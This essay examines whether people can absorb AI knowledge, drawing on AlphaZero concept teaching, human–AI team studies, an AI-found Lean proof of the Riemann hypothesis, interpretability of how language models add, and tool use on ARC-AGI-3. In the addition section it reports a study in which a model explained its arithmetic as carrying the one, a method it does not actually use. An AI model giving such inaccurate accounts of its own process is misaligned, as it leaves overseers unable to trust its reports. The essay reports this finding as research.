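AlphaZero learned chess the way its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned Go, and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters. PNAS published a later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

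When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns it into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers took pairs of continuations, one that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rejected, and looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

for every pair in a group. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Many lists of weights may satisfy this, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which sets most of them to zero. For example, if the preferred continuation gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the rejected one (0.3, 0.2, 0.6), putting all the weight on the first number separates them, since 0.9 is greater than 0.3. Each list of weights that works is a candidate concept.

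Most candidate concepts are useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating a concept, and kept the concept if this weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. They also dropped concepts they could reconstruct about as well from patterns in human games as from patterns in AlphaZero's games.

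Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They first solved some with no help, then studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest of these gains amounts to one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to this sort of puzzle. The researchers had removed every concept that a weaker network couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never absorb.

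Even so, this is some of the best evidence that people can learn and retain part of a machine's skill. One grandmaster said that an idea in AlphaZero's solution hadn't occurred to them. An engine would have supplied the move immediately, but only if the player had thought to ask about that position. After the lesson, the grandmasters found moves of this kind themselves, so the training reduced the loss that comes from not thinking to ask, which a better engine can't do.

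Much of what chess networks learn may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which do more to produce its strong play. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The network may instead use the human concepts early on and then discard them, much as someone adding a column of figures forgets the digits once they have the total.

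### When people and machines decide together

Outside chess, researchers have often compared people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

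People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). If scores on a test typically varied by 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points above people alone and about 2 points below the better of the two.

Two examples from MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work, show how differently this can turn out:

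| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people gained 14 of the 18 points by which the AI beat them, or a little over three-quarters of its advantage. They would have gained all 18 by accepting every answer. Overruling an AI helps only when the person is right more often than the AI in the cases where they disagree, and these people did little better than chance at telling fake reviews from real ones. The people looking at birds were better at their task than the AI, and seem to have known when to trust it.

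More generally, combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a text, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

The experiments are now old, and few used anything like a current language model. AI has since overtaken people in many more tasks, so by this pattern a person and an AI working together should more often do worse than the better of the two alone. People may also have become more willing to accept an AI's answer, which would help whenever the AI is better. The better of the two is also a hard standard to meet, because outside an experiment people may not know in advance which one is better.

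Later studies have found similar difficulties. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring, who gave AI predictions to fact-checkers and radiologists, with disappointing results. In the fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight but also made less effort when the AI was confident, which wasted some of the AI's skill and some of their own. It might work better to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people.

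Sometimes the machine has little skill to pass on. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025) developed a way to compare a person deciding alone, a person deciding with a machine's recommendations, and the machine deciding alone, when researchers can't see what would have happened after a different decision. They applied it to an experiment in which a judge deciding on cash bail received recommendations from a risk score in only some cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse.

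### Doctors against a diagnostic system

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) describes a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 simulated cases based on reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system asked questions and ordered tests in each case. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, it diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly, while 21 American and British generalist doctors diagnosed 19.9%.

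The doctors could not use search engines or textbooks, consult colleagues, or refer a case to a specialist. A generalist facing a puzzling illness would normally do several of these things, so the 65-point gap probably overstates the system's lead over a doctor at work.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of a built-in module. In MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis. In the same study, OpenAI's model o3 got about 79% right on its own and about 85% as part of the system. So some of the system's advantage came from organising the work, which a team of human doctors could also do. Most of it came from the model, but the study can't separate the effects of the model's medical knowledge, its speed and how thoroughly it checks unlikely diseases.

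The simulation also made the question much easier to formulate, because someone had already written up each patient as a case and requests for tests produced clear results. On a ward, a doctor has to notice signs, such as a patient being paler than yesterday, before anyone can type them in.

The comparison would be more useful to patients if it also included physicians who use the system. The hotel reviews suggest these physicians would score well above 20% but below 85%, because they would sometimes overrule a correct diagnosis. The bird example suggests they might do better than the system if they could recognise its mistakes. Which is more likely depends on which cases physicians get right that the system gets wrong, and overall scores don't show this.

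### A proof that is certain but not yet understood

Mathematics offers an extreme case, in which almost nothing is lost in putting the question and nearly everything is lost in reading the answer.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all the other zeros have a real part of ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

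On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that was found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

To trust such a proof, people need to read only the statement of the theorem. That statement could still be wrong. For example, a version that did not exclude −2, −4 and the other negative even integers would be false, because ζ(−2) is zero and the real part of −2 is not ½. But Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, and several separately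 written checkers accepted the proof.

Mathematicians can use the result immediately. In the 1970s, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to be right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the form the test needs, so anyone can now rely on the test without reading any Lean.

The result has been hard to explain. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no readable paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.

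Much of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems five days after the original, as Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who read a line a minute for eight hours every day would need 97 years for the original and about five months for the compact edition of the shorter proof, which has about 76,000 lines. The "readable" edition has about 300,000 lines and would take nearly two years at that pace. It may still be the better choice, since a line that packs in several steps can take much longer than a minute to follow.

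A written proof alongside the Lean code doesn't always help a reader understand the verified argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier AI result, OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found that its Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, so a person who studied the written version would be learning an argument that the computer had never checked.

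### What mathematicians want from a proof

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they describe solving problems as a stand-in for the real goal, conceptual understanding. For generations, solving a famous problem also brought understanding, because it required a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. An AI can now provide the solution without that understanding. The medallists warn that large numbers of true-or-false answers could harm the field.

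The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Someone who treats mathematics as a service that returns answers will often ask the wrong question. The chess beginner has the same problem, and a machine that answers every question perfectly doesn't solve it. Cohn also thinks that current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which tend to be messy and needlessly complicated.

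De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and propose counting an argument as a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved. This seems an odd use of the word, because the computer checks leave less room for error than most published proofs do. But their underlying complaint is the same as the medallists'.

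Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects these objections to seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept results that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages by many people. A community could interpret an AI's proof in the same way. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but his example is a good one. Unlike an AI's proof, though, each part of the classification had an author who understood it and could answer questions.

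Talking to a human author can help people understand an AI-assisted proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three such proofs by how well people have "digested" them. A result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, comes first because it has a proof written for people to read. A new Navier–Stokes result, with a clear strategy and a rough paper, comes second, and the Riemann proof comes last. Tao expects that having a human author to talk to will help with it. When an earlier AI-assisted result on fluids appeared in September, he learned some of its key ideas from one of the authors over the phone, and called this a refreshing change from communicating through AI.

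### Whether AI can help people understand

The medallists also accept in their declaration that AI could improve and speed up understanding, and the Riemann proof offers early signs of this. The day after its release, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had written a 164-page guide to it with Claude and two other AI systems, as a study aid. A day later the guide had grown to 265 pages. It is meant to explain the argument for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory, and it works through the simplest case in full.

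The guide is far from complete. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and that inequality from thirteen statements it doesn't prove. But a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true can now ask about thirteen statements in familiar terms, which is a much better starting point than 17 million lines of code.

The proof may also contain fewer unfamiliar ideas than its length suggests. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador maps the areas of mathematics it draws on and writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, people have already explained most of the pieces somewhere, and the difficulty is that nobody knows all of them. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the map automatically, so this is only a first impression.

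AI can help people read each other's work too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to help find problems in the draft and had told Vakil about them. A person reading one page every five minutes would have needed 78 hours to read the draft once.

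*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive introduction for beginners that the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request. Readers move a slider to change *s* and watch how fast the terms of the sum shrink. When *s* is 1 or less, the terms don't shrink fast enough for the sum to settle on a total. Like other good diagrams, it lets readers see some of what they would otherwise have to work out.

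None of these examples includes a measurement of what anyone learned. A guide can grow by a hundred pages in a day without its readers understanding any more, and people often think they understand a clear explanation until they have to use it. The grandmaster experiment suggests a better test. Researchers could have some mathematicians study part of the Riemann proof with AI help and others study it without, then test both groups, without AI, on new problems that need the same ideas.

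It is also unclear who would do the explaining. Cohn notes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", comparable to what people used to get for solving an open problem. Until something like this happens, a young mathematician who spends two years making the Riemann proof understandable may have little to show a hiring committee.

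## What AI systems hold inside and what they take from outside

Some AI systems have built-in representations for subjects such as proteins and arithmetic, as the case for an AI advantage assumes, and researchers have partly worked out what these representations look like. But AI systems also keep notes, run code and call calculators, much as people do.

### AlphaFold's table of pairs

The 2021 version of AlphaFold produces the protein shape that chemists see in a viewer by working largely on a table with a row and a column for every amino acid. For a protein the size of myoglobin, with about 150 amino acids, the table has about 22,500 cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers about how one amino acid relates to another, including roughly how far apart they are.

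The distances have to be consistent with one another. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 10 Å apart. So AlphaFold revises the cell for the pair A–C using the cells for A–B and B–C, and repeats this with every amino acid as B. One revision of the whole table covers about 3.4 million triangles, and the network revises the table in 48 successive blocks. The designers arranged the connections so that the three sides of a triangle could influence one another, but they didn't program in the rule about distances. The network learned the rest from known structures.

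This comes close to the modules Sotala described, because the network's layout exploits a regularity in its subject. A chemist could print the distances as a chart but couldn't reconcile millions of triangles by eye. AlphaFold still depends on ordinary search programs outside the network, which look through databases for related proteins before it starts. Related proteins help because amino acids that tend to change together over evolution are often in contact. The 2021 version was much less accurate when the search found fewer than about 30 related sequences.

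### How a language model adds 36 and 59

GPT-J, a language model from 2021, learned to add while being trained to predict text. Its designers did not build in a part for arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J and two models of similar size add whole numbers below 100.

GPT-J turns each number into a list of 4,096 values. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that nine quantities capture most of what matters for addition. One is the size of the number, and the other eight are its coordinates on four circles, two for each circle. Counting upwards completes a turn of the first circle every 2 steps, and of the others every 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, each step is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6, 16, 26 and 36 all have the same position. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this arrangement a helix, because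 a point that circles while moving along a line traces one.

To add two numbers, the network in effect adds their angles, as someone moves a clock's hand five hours on from nine and gets two. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
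| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 195 |

The size of the number, which the network also tracks, rules out 195.

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0, that run in order. A few components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the positions of 36 and 59 to the place where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 combine these positions into the position for 95, and layers 19 to 27 turn that position into a score for each possible answer.

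Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving GPT-J a different sum, such as 20 + 59, and replacing its internal record of 20 with a reconstruction of 36 made from the nine quantities. The reconstruction pushed the model towards 95, the answer to 36 + 59, about 86% as strongly as the real record of 36 did. The researchers could not find out exactly how layers 14 to 18 combine the angles. The evidence for the method was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the three models, which may use other methods as well.

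GPT-J's internal values contain a very good number line, which seems simpler than four circles, but adding with the line alone is unreliable. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried it, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. A small inaccuracy on the line can turn 94 into 95, whereas those numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare using the circles instead of the line to people adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

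The circles also help explain GPT-J's mistakes. It got 80.5% of the sums right. When it gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. For 36 + 59, a typical mistake would be 85 instead of 95. GPT-J doesn't seem to be forgetting to carry the one, as a child might, because sums that need a carry were not significantly more common among these mistakes. The fault is probably in the last stage, when GPT-J scores the possible answers. The scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so 85 and 105 score nearly as high as 95, and a slight bias towards small numbers favours 85.

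GPT-J's built-in representation of numbers is partly a copy of an external one, Arabic numerals. It includes a circle that repeats every ten numbers, which makes sense only in base ten. GPT-J receives 36 as a single symbol, not as a 3 and a 6, so it must have learned that 36 and 46 have something in common from the way people use these symbols.

Anthropic's 2025 study of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used the same sum and described the mechanism somewhat differently. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language account, the model uses two paths at once, one to estimate the rough size of the answer and the other to find its last digit exactly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a reader's review of the study, describes a component on the second path that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It responds when one number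 ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. If the rough path gives about 92, the answer is 95, the only nearby number ending in 5, whereas an estimate of 88 would lead to 85.

When Anthropic asked an AI model how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The procedure it learned to describe is separate from the one it uses to add, so people can't rely on an AI's explanation of its own method.

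Neither model has a very good number module compared with a pocket calculator. Both models are also small or old, and a network trained only on arithmetic can do better. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) analyses small networks that learned just addition and subtraction, and finds that some of the addition circuits come to be used for both operations.

### Where built-in vision falls short

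Vision serves people well as a built-in module, but on one test it caused most of the elementary mistakes that AI models made. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

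The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols, which makes sense if the mistakes happen during perception, since more reasoning can't recover a detail the model never picked up, such as the colour of a letter.

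Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it overstates how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions have pictures. Still, models of the same generation can solve famous mathematical problems and sometimes miscount mugs, so an AI's built-in representations can be excellent for one subject and worse than an ordinary person's for another. The exam excluded outside tools, but a model that has them can write code to crop and enlarge part of a photograph, much as a person uses a magnifying glass.

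### Written steps, code and calculators

A language model passes each symbol through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next one. If it writes down a partial result, it can read the result back and use all its layers again for the next step. A person doing multiplication benefits similarly from writing partial results on paper.

In 2022, Google researchers tested a model called PaLM on word problems from school mathematics. It solved 18% when it answered immediately and 57% when the examples in its prompt showed written working. Using a calculator for the arithmetic added only about two percentage points, probably because most of the remaining mistakes were in the reasoning.

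By 2025, models could write and run programs while solving a problem. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% on that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition, without tools and 99.5% with Python. The larger o3 improved from 88.9% to 98.4%. The competition has only 30 questions, and a program can solve some of them by trying every possibility, so the gain on other problems could be much smaller or larger.

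Proof checkers help with long arguments as calculators help with sums. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to millions of lines of Lean, and a network that is right on 99.9% of lines would still make thousands of mistakes. Lean can reject a faulty step whether a person or a network wrote it. People wrote Lean and its library, and use both too.

### The same model with and without its notes

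The clearest recent measurements of an outside aid's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games.

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and looked at the software that connected the model to the benchmark's games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends keeping the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compressing old material when the record gets long. The official software had done neither. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again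 every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. With the two changes, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long records. The first row below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

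| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Extra thinking can partly make up for lost notes. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, which preserves the notes, it was between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. At high effort, the adapter also cut the cost of the whole test from about $41,000 to about $19,000, most likely because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

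Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the surrounding software too much credit for the result. GPT-5.6 Sol also kept its reasoning and still scored only 38.3%, so a better model must account for much of the rest, even if the two tests weren't identical. But the ranking of models does depend on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

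It isn't clear whether reasoning that the software stores between moves should count as an outside tool. It is kept outside the network's parameters, which are the same in both setups, and read back later, so by that measure it is an external representation, like working on a page. But a person playing a game also remembers their plan from one move to the next without writing it down, and would do badly if their memory were wiped after every move. The standard setup takes away this kind of memory. Either way, none of the gain comes from a special module for puzzle games.

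ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra also invented a notation, a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves, and described the games in logical rules. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example of the shorthand that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and the direction a central part is facing. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, sees this as vindication but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The model apparently did better by writing down some of what it held inside in a compact form, as mathematicians do.

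Other researchers have made more use of a record that the model can consult. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model the full history of what it saw and did and let it search that history with code, which won them first place for papers in the 2026 competition.

### Reasoning without words

Writing has drawbacks for a network too, because it leaves out most of the information in the network's internal state. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, calculates a state of 768 numbers just before choosing each symbol. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 symbols, so each one it writes can carry at most 16 bits.

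In December 2024, researchers at Meta and their collaborators described a method called Coconut, which skips the writing. The network feeds its internal state straight back in as the next input for several steps, then answers in words. They trained GPT-2 to work in this way and in two others:

| Task | Answer at once | Written steps | Internal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
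| Finding a route through a web of statements | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

In the second task, the network is given many statements such as "every A is a B" and has to work out which of two categories something belongs to. Several chains of statements lead away from the starting point, and most don't lead to the answer. A written step can follow only one chain, much as a drawing has to put the cup on one side of the plate. The researchers found signs that an internal state can represent several chains at once, with the bad ones dropped later.

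Written steps did better than internal steps on the mathematics problems. One possible reason is that a written 7 stays exactly a 7, while a value passed along inside a network can drift slightly at each step. A person or a program can also check written steps. GPT-2 is much smaller than current models, so these scores are weak evidence about what a large network could do with internal steps. They suggest that the better method depends on the task, as it does when people choose between diagrams and sentences.

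### Cheaper consultations

People can use Python and Lean too, but an AI can write queries and read the results much faster. A person who takes 21 seconds per query would need nearly six hours for a thousand queries. An AI that needs half a second to write the query and read the result, plus one second for the tool to run, would finish in 25 minutes. The AI could therefore check guesses that a person would leave unchecked, and its work would look more insightful even if it had no special grasp of the subject.

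Part of an AI's lead over people may come from being able to consult tools more easily. Researchers could measure how much by giving a person and an AI the same tool and the same limited number of uses. If the AI's lead shrank sharply, most of it would have come from consulting the tool more easily.

ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough version of this test, because each move is like a consultation in which the player tries something and the game shows the result. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. More frequent consultation can't explain that, so the model must have chosen more informative moves or learned more from each one. It may also have thought for longer between moves, while people often try something because it takes less effort than thinking, like the Tetris players who turned pieces more than they needed to. If so, the people could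 probably have saved some moves by thinking harder.

### Absorbing a tool

If an AI uses a tool often, developers can train it on the tool's answers until it produces similar answers without the tool.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second rating each legal move, which produced about 15 billion ratings. The network, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these ratings from the position alone, and it plays the move it rates highest. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

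In a tournament between programs, the network was rated about 400 points below Stockfish, which by the usual formula means it would score about one point in eleven games against Stockfish. The network also had trouble finishing off games it had clearly won. When it rated all of its best moves as almost certain to win, its ratings did not single out the one that made progress, so it could keep playing without getting closer to a win. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so their player without search still relied on Stockfish's search occasionally.

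Networks can also learn to do internally what they first did in writing. Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to multiply by writing out every step, then removed the steps a few at a time while training continued. By the end it could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. When trained only on questions and answers, GPT-2 failed beyond four digits.

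Training a network to multiply internalises the skill, as practising with a mental abacus does for people. Mental abacus users need years of practice and can hold only three or four columns at once, whereas the multiplying network handled nine digits and every copy of it has the skill immediately. If easy access to external tools is only part of AI systems' lead over people today, this kind of training could replace some of that access with built-in modules.

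Training a network to do a tool's job is worthwhile only in some cases. Producing the chess ratings alone would have taken a single processor about 24 years, which makes sense only for a skill the network will use very often. A calculator is still more accurate than a network that is right 99% of the time, and information a network learned from a database would go out of date. When a stronger version of Stockfish appears, people who use it directly only have to install it, while the network would need new ratings and more training.
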